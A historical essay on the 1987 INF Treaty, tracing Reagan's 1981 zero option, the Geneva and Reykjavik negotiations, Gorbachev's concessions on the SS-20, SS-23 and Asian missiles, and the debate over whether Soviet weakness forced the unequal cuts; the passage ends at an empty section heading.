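# Soviet acceptance of the zero option and the unequal cuts of the INF Treaty

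## The missiles, Reagan's 1981 offer and the final count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty committed the Soviet Union and the United States to destroying all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987. It classed the missiles as intermediate-range (1,000 to 5,500 kilometres) or shorter-range (500 to 1,000 kilometres) and gave both countries three years to destroy them. By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the historians Gassert, Geiger and Wentker in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each side remove and keep the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August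 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile that violated it.

The core of the treaty was an American idea that Reagan proposed in November 1981 and Moscow turned down. Six years later Gorbachev accepted a wider version, the "global double zero", which left neither country any missiles of either group in Europe or Asia. The Soviet Union made the larger cut because it had more missiles and both sides had to reach the same level. An observer could explain a rival's agreement to give up more in three ways. The rival may be too weak to hold out, in which case further pressure might win further concessions. Its aims may have changed, in which case pressure might spoil an opportunity. Or the weapons may have been worth less to it than their number suggests, in which case an observer can learn only a little from the concession.

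### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

Soviet missiles had threatened Western Europe for decades before the dispute began. The older types, the SS-4 and the SS-5, carried one warhead each and were inaccurate, hard to move and slow to prepare for firing. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to replace them with the SS-20. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a history by former American officials (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), the SS-20 had a range of 5,000 kilometres, three accurate warheads, solid fuel and a mobile launcher that its crew could hide until firing. It could strike most West European capitals from deep inside the Soviet Union. Its range was just under the 5,500 kilometres at which SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic (long-range) weapons, classed a missile as intercontinental.

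The American government was not especially worried at first, since its strategic forces already covered the threat. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, raised the alarm in a speech in late 1977, warning that the SS-20 was widening the Soviet advantage in Europe just as the superpowers were about to formalize parity in their strategic arsenals. If those arsenals balanced each other, Europeans had reason to wonder whether an American president would risk a strike on American cities to defend theirs. American missiles in Europe would make the promise to defend it easier to believe. The fear that this promise would weaken without them was called decoupling, and it returned whenever someone proposed removing the missiles.

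NATO settled its reply on 12 December 1979. Under the "dual-track" decision, the United States would negotiate with Moscow over these weapons while preparing to deploy 572 new missiles from late 1983 in case the talks failed. Of the new missiles, 108 were Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles that would replace the same number of shorter-range Pershing IAs in West Germany. The Americans gave the Pershing II's range as 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet negotiators put it at about 2,400, enough to reach Moscow. The other 464 were ground-launched cruise missiles, a land version of the navy's Tomahawk. They flew farther than the Pershing II but much more slowly, on a course that was hard to observe and intercept. The West German government refused to be the only host, so the plan spread the cruise missiles across Britain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany.

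### The offer of 18 November 1981

Reagan inherited this plan. Twelve days before the talks were to open in Geneva, he said at the National Press Club in Washington that the United States would cancel the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* (2013) reprints the passage. The offer became known as the "zero option", and Reagan soon used the name too.

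Reagan asked Moscow to scrap existing missiles in return for the cancellation of a planned American deployment. He counted 1,100 Soviet warheads on the three types, 750 of them on SS-20s. With three warheads on each SS-20 and one on each older missile, that makes about 250 SS-20s and 350 older missiles, so Moscow would have scrapped roughly 600 missiles that were ready to fire. The United States had no comparable missile in Europe, having dismantled its last one more than fifteen years earlier, and its planned deployment depended on five allied governments holding firm against large protest movements at home. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had lunch with the American negotiator Paul Nitze on the day of the speech and told him that he could not believe the president was serious, according to Nitze's own notes, quoted in the biography chapter *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*.

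Dobrynin had grounds for his doubt. The zero option originated in Europe, but its champion in Washington was Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and a determined critic of arms control. Time reported that Perle extended it to the SS-20s in Asia because crews could move them west. His superior, Caspar Weinberger, put the case for the proposal to the National Security Council on 13 October 1981. Weinberger predicted that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it and that the Americans would come out of it as the "White Hats".

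A memorandum to the director of central intelligence four weeks later was blunter about the talks on theatre nuclear forces (TNF, the older name for INF). The CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981) reported a general consensus that no conceivable agreement was both negotiable with Moscow and in the American interest. The main aims of the talks were therefore political: to keep allied governments behind the deployment and to persuade the public in Europe and America that Soviet intransigence stood in the way of arms control. The memorandum added that Perle thought the allies would refuse the missiles in the end and that the programme made little military sense anyway, which would mean he was proposing to trade away weapons he never expected to have.

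In interviews published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' oral histories, Thomas Graham of the government's arms control agency recalled that people saw the zero option as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Peter Swiers of the State Department remembered draft instructions under which the delegation would make the offer, hear the refusal, say thank you and go home, leaving NATO to deploy its missiles. Someone then added an instruction to listen to the Soviet side as well, which Swiers thought had kept the talks alive. Both men were speaking many years later, and both had worked for agencies that lost the argument over the opening position. Those agencies had wanted to propose the lowest possible equal level, with zero as the preferred outcome, while the Pentagon wanted to propose only zero.

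Officials who expected Moscow to refuse the offer did not necessarily want a refusal. Weinberger told the council that the proposal would set the Soviets back on their heels whether they rejected it or accepted it. The CIA's arms control staff favoured what they called a credible zero option, one that would leave the United States better off militarily than before the SS-20 if Moscow accepted. They therefore opposed Weinberger's further demand that Moscow also dismantle a shorter-range missile, the SS-12/22, arguing that this would seem unserious to the allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the other agency heads also preferred to limit that missile separately, and Reagan's speech did not mention it.

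The evidence that Reagan meant the offer comes from private records. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1981) for the day of the speech describes it as a request that Russia join in the "total elimination" of medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe. In a diary entry of January 1982, he wrote that he had told Nitze that even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many. Minutes of a meeting in December 1984, quoted in War on the Rocks, give his goal as the elimination of all nuclear weapons. These records are stronger evidence than the speech's promise to negotiate in good faith, which a propagandist would also have made. He also paid attention to propaganda. In the January 1982 entry he insisted that only Moscow should ever break off the talks, and according to the History News Network, he later recalled Weinberger's argument that the offer would put Moscow on the defensive in Europe.

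Most likely, Reagan supported the proposal because he wanted zero, and the Pentagon supported it because it expected a refusal. Soviet leaders in 1981 could see only the proposal and had to guess at the intentions behind it, much as Americans would have to do with Gorbachev's offer six years later. The documents suggest that Dobrynin guessed right about some of the people involved but wrong about Reagan, the most important of them.

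### Talks, walkout and return

The Geneva talks opened on 30 November 1981 with Nitze facing the Soviet diplomat Yuli Kvitsinsky. They disagreed over what equality meant. The Americans wanted equal ceilings for the two superpowers, so the side with more would cut more. The Soviets held that a balance already existed if one counted American aircraft and the British and French nuclear forces on the Western side. They proposed a limit of 600 missiles and aircraft for each side, falling to 300 in 1990, which by their count left no room for any Pershing IIs. The American draft treaty of February 1982 applied the zero option to intermediate-range missiles everywhere, but included only constraints on shorter-range missiles.

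In July 1982 Nitze tried to break the deadlock on his own. On a walk in the woods outside Geneva, he and Kvitsinsky sketched a deal under which each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, four to a launcher, for 300 warheads. The Soviet Union would have 225 warheads on its SS-20s in Europe and no more than 90 SS-20s in Asia. Both governments rejected the deal. Perle and Weinberger objected to losing the Pershing II. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, the Kremlin probably calculated that it could keep American missiles out of Europe altogether by holding out. In his interview, Swiers also made a technical case for zero. Inspectors could hardly count mobile missiles that crews could hide, but under a complete ban the sight of even one would prove a violation.

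By the spring of 1983 Reagan was ready to settle for less than the zero option, at least for a time. He noted in his diary that Nitze should offer an interim reduction "while still claiming zero is our ultimate goal", and the Americans then proposed equal numbers of warheads above zero. That autumn Moscow proposed what it called equal reductions, in which it would remove 572 warheads if NATO cancelled its 572 missiles. Nitze counted 360 Soviet SS-20s in November 1983, or 1,080 warheads on that type alone. Equal cuts would have left the Soviet Union with more than 500 warheads and the United States with none.

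A second dispute had begun by then. On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to develop defences against ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it "insane". The two countries had limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, and Moscow wanted to use that treaty to restrict SDI. From then on, the fate of the missiles in Europe was tied to the dispute over SDI.

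The first cruise missiles reached Britain in the autumn of 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the Pershing IIs, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out. Moscow also broke off START, the separate negotiations on strategic weapons. Bohlen and colleagues write that most analysts concluded the Soviets had little interest in an agreement during these two years, because they were counting on European protest to stop the deployment. The protests failed to stop it, and missiles kept arriving through 1984. By the end of that year Moscow was quietly signalling that it would return to negotiations.

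In January 1985 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on new talks in three groups, covering INF, START, and defence and space. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's history of the treaty, the two governments agreed to consider all three subjects "in their interrelationship". To Moscow, this meant that an agreement on INF missiles could wait until Washington made concessions on SDI. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev became general secretary, and the Soviet side kept the link in some form until he dropped it in February 1987.

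### The final count

The missiles that the two countries went on to destroy break down as follows, on the figures that Gassert and colleagues give.

| Group | Soviet missiles | American missiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range | 889 (654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4) | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 ground-launched cruise missiles) | 212 |
| Shorter-range | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) | 169 (Pershing IA) | 788 |
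| Total | 1,846 | 846 | 1,000 |

The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States, and the shorter-range group, which Reagan's speech had not named, accounted for 788 of that difference. The three Soviet types that the speech did name add up to 809 missiles, less than half of the Soviet total. (The speech also did not mention the SSC-X-4, a Soviet ground-launched cruise missile.) That is not much larger than the 677 American missiles destroyed of the types that Reagan had offered to cancel. Under the 1981 offer, the Soviet Union would have scrapped some 600 deployed missiles and the United States none. The Soviet Union got visibly better terms by 1987 on the part of the bargain it had originally refused, because there were now American missiles to destroy.

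Gorbachev's decision to give up the shorter-range missiles is harder to explain. The Soviet Union had more than five times as many as the United States, and he gave them all up even though the United States had asked only to constrain them in its 1982 draft.

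## How Moscow came to accept, 1986 to 1987

Gorbachev's first plan to rid Europe of intermediate-range missiles came from his generals. In the spring of 1985, soon after Gorbachev took office, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev of the General Staff, the planning headquarters of the Soviet armed forces, had a few officers start work in secret on a programme to abolish all nuclear weapons. Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, supported them. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until the leadership and the Americans seemed likely to listen. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, traces what happened next from memoirs, interviews and Soviet papers. The opportunity came after Gorbachev met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985 and discovered that the president also wanted abolition. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee,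 discussed the plan in early January 1986, and Gorbachev made it public on 15 January.

The National Security Archive (2016), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the programme's three stages. In the first, the two superpowers would halve their strategic weapons over five to eight years and agree to eliminate all medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and every nuclear power would give up its tactical (battlefield) weapons and stop testing. From 1995, they would eliminate their remaining nuclear weapons. The programme also called for a ban on space weapons and strict observance of the ABM Treaty, so the offer on Europe still came with limits on SDI.

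Abolition suited the General Staff because nuclear weapons in Europe threatened to cancel the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Warsaw Pact doctrine required armies to advance 150 kilometres a day, but in studies in 1968 and 1972 the General Staff's own think tank found that on a nuclear battlefield they would not manage 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control specialist, later recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept abolition, Moscow could use its conventional advantage to the full. But the Soviet drafters thought acceptance very unlikely. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, said that, like the Americans who drafted the zero option in 1981, they wanted a strong negotiating position and good propaganda.

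Gorbachev took the plan more seriously than its drafters did, as Reagan had with his. Anatoly Chernyaev, who became his foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs" because he believed nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. According to Grachev, accepting a plan Akhromeyev had drafted also allowed Gorbachev to trap his generals into supporting deep cuts. The diary is better evidence than the recollections of Grachev and Starodubov, who both published some twenty years later.

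Reagan's reply of 22 February addressed only the part of Gorbachev's proposal that dealt with missiles in Europe. Gorbachev complained about this to visiting American congressmen in April, asking why, if they thought the proposal was propaganda, they didn't accept it and test him.

### The concessions at Reykjavik

In August 1986, frustrated by the slow talks in Geneva, Gorbachev decided to ask Reagan for a quick meeting. In *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Holloway describes how the Soviet position changed in the last days before they met. Akhromeyev, Kornienko and another senior diplomat wrote a draft that opened with nuclear tests and weapons in space. Chernyaev told Gorbachev that the draft would not stun Reagan as Gorbachev hoped. He advised opening with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons, then proposing to eliminate all medium-range missiles in Europe and leaving the British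 and French forces aside. Gorbachev rejected the draft and adopted most of this advice. He told the Politburo that if Moscow refused to give way on particular questions, it would end up in an arms race "beyond our strength".

Gorbachev's colleagues were less comfortable, and some, including KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, warned him not to use the word "concessions" in the talks, according to the National Security Archive (2006). Gorbachev still suggested concessions on intermediate-range missiles and on the British and French weapons at the Politburo's last session before the trip, on 8 October.

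Moscow's demand to count British and French nuclear forces had stood in the way of an agreement since 1981. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) reports that in October 1983, shortly before the Soviet walkout, Andropov offered terms that would have left about 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe. Their 420 warheads roughly matched the number Moscow counted in the British and French forces. Once Gorbachev stopped counting those forces, he had no argument left for keeping SS-20s in Europe while the Americans kept no such missiles there.

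Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. They disagreed at first over the Soviet missiles in Asia. In the American record, published by the National Security Archive, Reagan tells Gorbachev he is disappointed because Gorbachev's last letter had promised a formula for Asia and he now seemed to be backing away from it. They settled on 100 warheads each worldwide and none in Europe, a formula Reagan described in a statement (Reagan Library, 1987). The Soviet Union would keep its 100 in Asia. It had at least 1,188 warheads on its SS-20s at the start of 1985, so this was a cut of more than 90 percent.

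Savranskaya and Blanton describe the Soviet move as complete acceptance of the zero option, which slightly overstates it because 100 warheads would remain. Akhromeyev, who led the Soviet experts through a night of talks, had agreed to these cuts only as part of a package that also covered strategic weapons, the ABM Treaty and limits on SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused, so the two leaders went home without an agreement.

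### Why Gorbachev untied the package

Moscow had tied INF to SDI because it feared American weapons in space. By early 1987 that fear had weakened. In a background paper for Reykjavik, reprinted by Holloway, Soviet officials estimated that their country was four or five years behind the United States in research on space-based defences, but they did not expect full-scale deployment until after 2010. Scientists such as Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev did not believe SDI was feasible, and Gorbachev's scientists had told him that extra warheads and decoys could defeat it cheaply. He had told the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" as early as March 1986. On 30 October, less than three weeks after Reykjavik, he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, were discussing a new position that would let the Americans test SDI in the air and on the ground, but not in space. Gromyko, Shevardnadze's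 predecessor, thought this a serious concession.

The fear of SDI persisted. In September 1987 Gorbachev was still writing to Reagan about "strategic offensive weapons in space", and he kept SDI tied to START. But he seems to have concluded that the threat was too distant to justify holding up a treaty on the missiles in Europe.

Several people urged Gorbachev to separate the two subjects early in 1987. At a forum on nuclear weapons in Moscow, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from exile, called for quick progress even if that meant negotiating on INF alone. The writer Frances FitzGerald later credited Sakharov's speech with the change, but Savranskaya and Blanton find that Gorbachev's internal documents point to other people. In the first week of February, a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, visited Moscow. Akhromeyev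 told the visitors, who included Henry Kissinger, that the package stood, and they answered that this made further progress impossible.

Alexander Yakovlev, a Central Committee secretary and close ally of Gorbachev, used this visit as the occasion to write a long memorandum, dated 25 February 1987. The National Security Archive (2019) calls it the most powerful single argument for untying the package. Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics rather than from Soviet security or SDI, which the Archive finds surprising. The right wing dominated the administration, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan, and less than two years of his presidency remained. Gorbachev's main goal was a treaty halving strategic weapons. Yakovlev reasoned that to sign one with Reagan, Gorbachev had to conclude a separate INF agreement as soon as possible and show that he was serious.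 Yakovlev implied that this would take concessions, but none that would harm Soviet security.

Yakovlev also had reason to act that week because the Soviet Union was about to end its moratorium on nuclear tests, with the first explosion due on 26 February. He expected this to damage the image of perestroika, Gorbachev's programme of reform, in Europe, and thought a major new proposal would offset the harm.

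The Politburo met on the day of the test. Gromyko formally proposed untying the package, although the National Security Archive thinks the leaders had most likely settled this beforehand in the Kremlin's Walnut Room. Gorbachev argued that nothing else would restart the talks in Geneva. He wanted to invite Shultz to Moscow, finish the INF treaty quickly and then move on to strategic weapons. Shevardnadze repeated Yakovlev's point that Moscow had to win back the trust of the European public after the test. Yegor Ligachev, a senior party secretary, and Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, also spoke in favour, as did every other member present.

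Their unanimity is weak evidence of what the military wanted. Sokolov later criticized the treaty for conceding too much. Savranskaya and Blanton report that the military saw the decision as caving in to Reagan, but that at first nobody wanted to oppose the general secretary openly. Savranskaya interviewed General Anatoly Gribkov in 1996.

The reasons on record for the February decision are therefore the American calendar, European opinion and the deadlock in Geneva. Yakovlev was writing to persuade, and his arguments explain why Gorbachev acted that month better than why he wanted a treaty at all, which is clearer from earlier records. In October Gorbachev had told the Politburo that his main goal was to prevent a new stage in the arms race, and in a summit preparation session he called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, likewise names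 SDI and the Pershings as the Politburo's two particular concerns when Gorbachev came to power.

Later accounts give other explanations. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in March 1988 that American persistence and the solidarity of the NATO allies were the main reasons for the outcome. Savranskaya and Blanton emphasize the new trust that grew out of the two summits. The trust explanation fits poorly with the records from that winter. On 1 December 1986 Gorbachev complained angrily that the Americans were doing nothing in the spirit of Reykjavik, and at the February session he was still frustrated that they had retreated from it. He may have trusted Reagan more than he had in 1985, but he presented the decision to his colleagues as a way to move a reluctant opponent.

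Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. He said the Soviet Union was ready to sign "without delay" a treaty removing medium-range missiles from Europe (HISTORY.com, *Gorbachev calls for nuclear weapons treaty*, 2009). He did not extend the offer to START. Moscow still demanded an agreement on missile defence before it would agree to deep cuts in strategic weapons, and dropped that demand only in September 1989.

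### The shorter-range missiles and the SS-23

The shorter-range missiles were still in dispute. After walking out of the arms talks in 1983, the Soviet Union had moved SS-12s into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the Americans wanted the treaty to limit these missiles. On 10 April 1987 Gorbachev offered to freeze the shorter-range missiles and then cut them. When Shultz came to Moscow three days later, Shevardnadze agreed in principle that the treaty would cover them, and Gorbachev confirmed this on 14 April.

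Shultz insisted on equality. Under the American terms he sums up in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet Union would destroy its missiles stationed in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and the United States would have the right to match whatever Moscow kept. The United States had no such missiles deployed, so an equal limit above zero would have allowed it to bring new ones into Europe. Gorbachev tried hard to talk Shultz out of this and proposed zero for both sides. According to Time's *Now Super Zero*, he offered to get rid of all Soviet shorter-range missiles in Europe if the Americans promised not to bring any in. Shultz, clearly surprised, replied that he would have to consult the allies.

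This exchange largely explains why Gorbachev gave up so many more shorter-range missiles than the Americans had originally asked for. Every missile he kept would have entitled the United States to add one, just as he was trying to get the Pershing IIs out of Europe. The Soviet lead was worth having only while the Americans deployed no such missiles of their own, and Shultz was telling him that they might. In June the Pentagon showed how easily they could do so by proposing to convert Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version and hand them to West Germany.

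The most bitter argument in Moscow concerned one missile, the SS-23, which the Soviets called the Oka. It was new, highly mobile and a source of pride to the military. Soviet officials gave its range as 400 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum of 500. Shultz told Gorbachev that the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe unless Moscow counted the Oka as having a range of more than 500 kilometres. Gorbachev repeatedly accused the Americans of forcing concessions out of him and of failing to treat the Soviet Union as a great power. Shultz replied, "I'm weeping for you," and Gorbachev gave way.

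Gorbachev made the concession without telling his generals. Akhromeyev and Sokolov both strongly opposed including the SS-23. Akhromeyev normally attended every meeting on INF, but this time he was invited only to the later part, when the conversation had moved on to strategic weapons, and nobody told him what Gorbachev had agreed. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Shevardnadze later defended himself by writing that Akhromeyev had sat next to Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles, but the transcripts contradict this. On 16 April Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", and the National Security Archive found no mention of specific concessions on shorter-range missiles in the record of that session.

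Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". In late May Mathias Rust, an amateur pilot from West Germany, flew a light aircraft through hundreds of miles of Soviet airspace and landed in central Moscow. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with Dmitry Yazov, who was more loyal. When officers tried to reopen the question of the SS-23 that summer and autumn, the leadership threatened them with party discipline.

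Savranskaya and Blanton found papers that complicate a common account in Russian memoirs, that Moscow surrendered the SS-23 although the treaty should never have covered it. On 16 October 1987 the Five, the main Soviet committee on arms control, considered whether to tell the Americans the missile's true range. Akhromeyev presented the item. The reference paper put the range at up to 600 kilometres with a modification called the Oka-U. It recommended keeping this from the Americans and holding to 400, the distance at which the military had tested the missile. Since Gorbachev had already conceded the SS-23, it suggested lowering the treaty's minimum range to 400 kilometres, which would also have covered the Lance-2, a planned American missile, but the minimum stayed at 500.

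Shultz was therefore right to be suspicious, at least of the modified version, and the critics' case against Gorbachev is weaker than it appears in their memoirs. But only the developers and a small circle of senior officers knew how far the missile could fly, so Gorbachev may not have known in April. The record of the meeting suggests that he yielded to the threat of matching American missiles.

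### From double zero to signature

During the same talks on 14 April, Gorbachev told Shultz for the first time that he would accept the global double zero. Shultz's instructions probably did not allow him to pursue it, and the National Security Archive thinks he did not understand the offer. Two days later Shevardnadze complained to the Politburo that the Americans wanted to keep their 100 warheads and opposed a global zero. When Gorbachev gave up the Asian missiles in July, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Yields on Mid-Range Missiles* reported that he had dropped the Kremlin's insistence on retaining them, although he had already offered this privately in April.

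NATO endorsed the double zero on 12 June, and on 9 July Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would adopt the global version. He knew the military objected to the imbalance in the cuts, and he raised it himself. He said that even disproportionate cuts were justified because the intention was to clear Europe of nuclear weapons. He added that including missiles like the SS-23 would "deliver a blow" to the Pershings in West Germany. He also called for a "third zero" to remove tactical nuclear weapons from Europe, but the treaty did not remove them.

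Gorbachev announced the decision to give up the 100 warheads in Asia on 22 July, in written answers to an Indonesian newspaper, Merdeka, and presented it as a response to the concerns of Asian countries. He did not ask the Americans to remove their nuclear weapons from South Korea, the Philippines or the island of Diego Garcia in return, although Soviet military leaders had worried about American bombers at bases in Asia. Moscow also had a more practical reason, since Washington claimed the right to station 100 warheads of its own in Alaska, within range of Soviet territory, if the Soviet Union kept its 100 in Asia. As with the shorter-range missiles, the Americans could claim the right to match any Soviet number above zero.

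That left 72 Pershing IA missiles that belonged to West Germany and carried warheads under American control. Washington refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. On 26 August, after what Reagan described as a private plea, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, promised to eliminate them once the superpowers had destroyed their own missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton place Kohl's decision before the Politburo session of 9 July, but it came almost seven weeks after that session. Gorbachev had committed himself to the global double zero without Kohl's promise.

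Soviet negotiators still worried about the German missiles. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Final Agreement on Arms Pact Expected Today* reported that they had made a last-minute demand to keep 72 intermediate-range missiles until West Germany had dismantled its Pershings, and had then dropped it. The Americans had agreed to handle the warheads on the German missiles the same way as those on their own.

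By the time Shultz returned to Moscow later that month, the treaty was nearly finished. American officials expected Gorbachev to set a date for a summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Hitch May Not Hurt Strategic Pact Drive, U.S. Aide Says*, but he declined. On 23 October he pressed Shultz to start drafting the key provisions of a START treaty first, and complained that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". Five days later he wrote to Reagan that the one remaining obstacle was how long both countries would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty. Moscow wanted ten years. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December without a START treaty.

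The generals had given up their fight over the SS-23 only about a week earlier. At a Communist Party meeting in the General Staff's Legal and Treaty Department on 29 December, officers complained about the concessions and how the politicians had negotiated them. The department's head had helped to draft the abolition programme in 1985.

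## The view that pressure forced a weak Soviet Union to concede

The Soviet officers who complained about the treaty in December 1987 thought their side had lost. Many Americans agreed and credited their own government's toughness. Gassert and colleagues recount that Reagan took credit at the signing ceremony for inventing the zero option six years earlier. In 1992 George Bush, his vice-president and successor, recalled the critics who had wanted a nuclear freeze and said, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner quotes the remark in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* as the conventional wisdom about the treaty.

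On this view, NATO won the contest in 1983 by deploying its missiles despite the protests. This was a considerable achievement, since the dispute over the missiles had helped end Helmut Schmidt's coalition in West Germany the year before, as Becker-Schaum notes. Reagan's military build-up and SDI then raised the cost of competing just as the Soviet economy was failing, and Moscow accepted terms it had refused when its prospects looked better. William Inboden defends a full version of this account in *The Peacemaker*, a history of Reagan's foreign policy. A hostile review in The New Republic quotes him calling the outcome a "negotiated surrender" and describing a "trap" that Reagan had set for the Kremlin.

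Shultz held a milder version of this view. He thought strength and negotiation were "not alternative ways of going about things", because strength without an objective loses its meaning. Kieninger, a historian of Shultz's diplomacy, finds the same premise in NATO's dual-track decision of 1979, which assumed that lasting arms control had to begin with a build-up.

In November 1987 Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, told reporters that the Soviets "will pay whatever they have to" to conclude an agreement in time for the Washington summit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratification of Arms Treaty Called Vital*, he was referring to the last few details of a treaty he considered "99% done". He was right about those final weeks, since Gorbachev signed without the START provisions he had asked for in October. The remark offers little evidence of why Gorbachev had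 accepted the zero option.

If a rival concedes because it has no choice, the sensible policy is to hold firm and ask for more. Scowcroft, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger all wanted to do so by making the treaty depend on eliminating the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. In April 1987 Nixon and Kissinger warned Reagan that signing without major changes would be "a profound mistake". Administration officials believed that the demand about conventional forces would kill the treaty and never pressed it.

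Nobody therefore knows how Gorbachev would have answered. In December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops. Supporters of the pressure view can take this as proof that Reagan could have won more concessions a year earlier, but one can just as easily argue that Gorbachev felt able to make the cut because the treaty had already improved relations.

### Economic decline and the Soviet conservatives

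The scholarly version of the argument relies more on Soviet decline than on Reagan. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that Soviet leaders had much stronger economic reasons to retreat than earlier studies had allowed. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, according to CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet growth. A smaller gap with Germany, 0.8 points a year, led Britain to rethink its whole foreign policy before the First World War.

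The Soviet Union was also trying to catch up with a much richer opponent. The CIA estimated that its economy peaked at 57 per cent of the size of the American economy in 1970. It spent 15 to 20 per cent of its output on defence in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. In 1987 it produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced more than eight million. Soviet generals worried that the next generation of weapons would depend on microelectronics that their industry could not supply. Wohlforth, writing separately, argues that standard realist theories, which explain foreign policy by the balance of power, predict that a state in this position will appease the stronger one.

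Figures like these cannot show what Soviet leaders were thinking, so Brooks and Wohlforth looked at the officials who were least sympathetic to Gorbachev's ideas. If new ideas had caused the change of policy, these officials should have wanted a different policy. Many of the conservatives opposed particular concessions, including the one on the SS-23, but few had an alternative to the general retreat. Yazov, who became defence minister in 1987 and joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, said in a 1999 interview that the Soviet Union had "simply lacked the power" to oppose the countries of NATO. Igor Belousov, who oversaw the defence industries from 1988, told colleagues that "we need START like we need bread and water".

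Most of this testimony concerns the Cold War in general or the later talks on strategic weapons, but two items deal with INF itself. On 4 October 1986, Gorbachev warned the Politburo about another arms race, saying "we will lose it, because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Brooks and Wohlforth report that, according to the same record, Ligachev and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, both more conservative than Gorbachev, argued for greater concessions on INF. At the Washington summit, Akhromeyev told Shultz that his country was in trouble and said, "That is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF".

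Akhromeyev's remark is the best single piece of evidence for the pressure view, because he had fought the concession on the SS-23 and was admitting weakness to the other side. But the remark comes from Shultz's memoirs, and Akhromeyev went on to say that the Soviet Union wanted to join the modern world and could not remain isolated. He was describing a country that needed better relations with the West, which could explain a lopsided treaty even if the Soviet Union could easily afford to keep the SS-20s it had already built.

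The timing is also a problem for this view. Brooks and Wohlforth date the radical turn in Gorbachev's foreign policy to 1988, when his first attempt to revive the economy had plainly failed. Before that, they write, he believed he had the resources to compete. His five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 raised military spending, and he tried to end the war in Afghanistan by escalating it. Yet he made the main concessions on INF between October 1986 and July 1987. The Soviet budget deficit was 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 and 6.2 per cent in 1987, and reached 11 per cent only in 1989. Gorbachev certainly feared the cost of a new arms race when he went to Reykjavik, but he gave up the missiles before the worst of the economic crisis.

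English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objected that Brooks and Wohlforth gave too much weight to material causes and too little to the reformers around Gorbachev. They disagree less about INF than this suggests. Brooks and Wohlforth say they cannot account for every bargaining position, and that ideas may explain the more detailed decisions. Dropping the British and French weapons from the count and separating INF from SDI were decisions of that kind.

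### How much of the pressure was American

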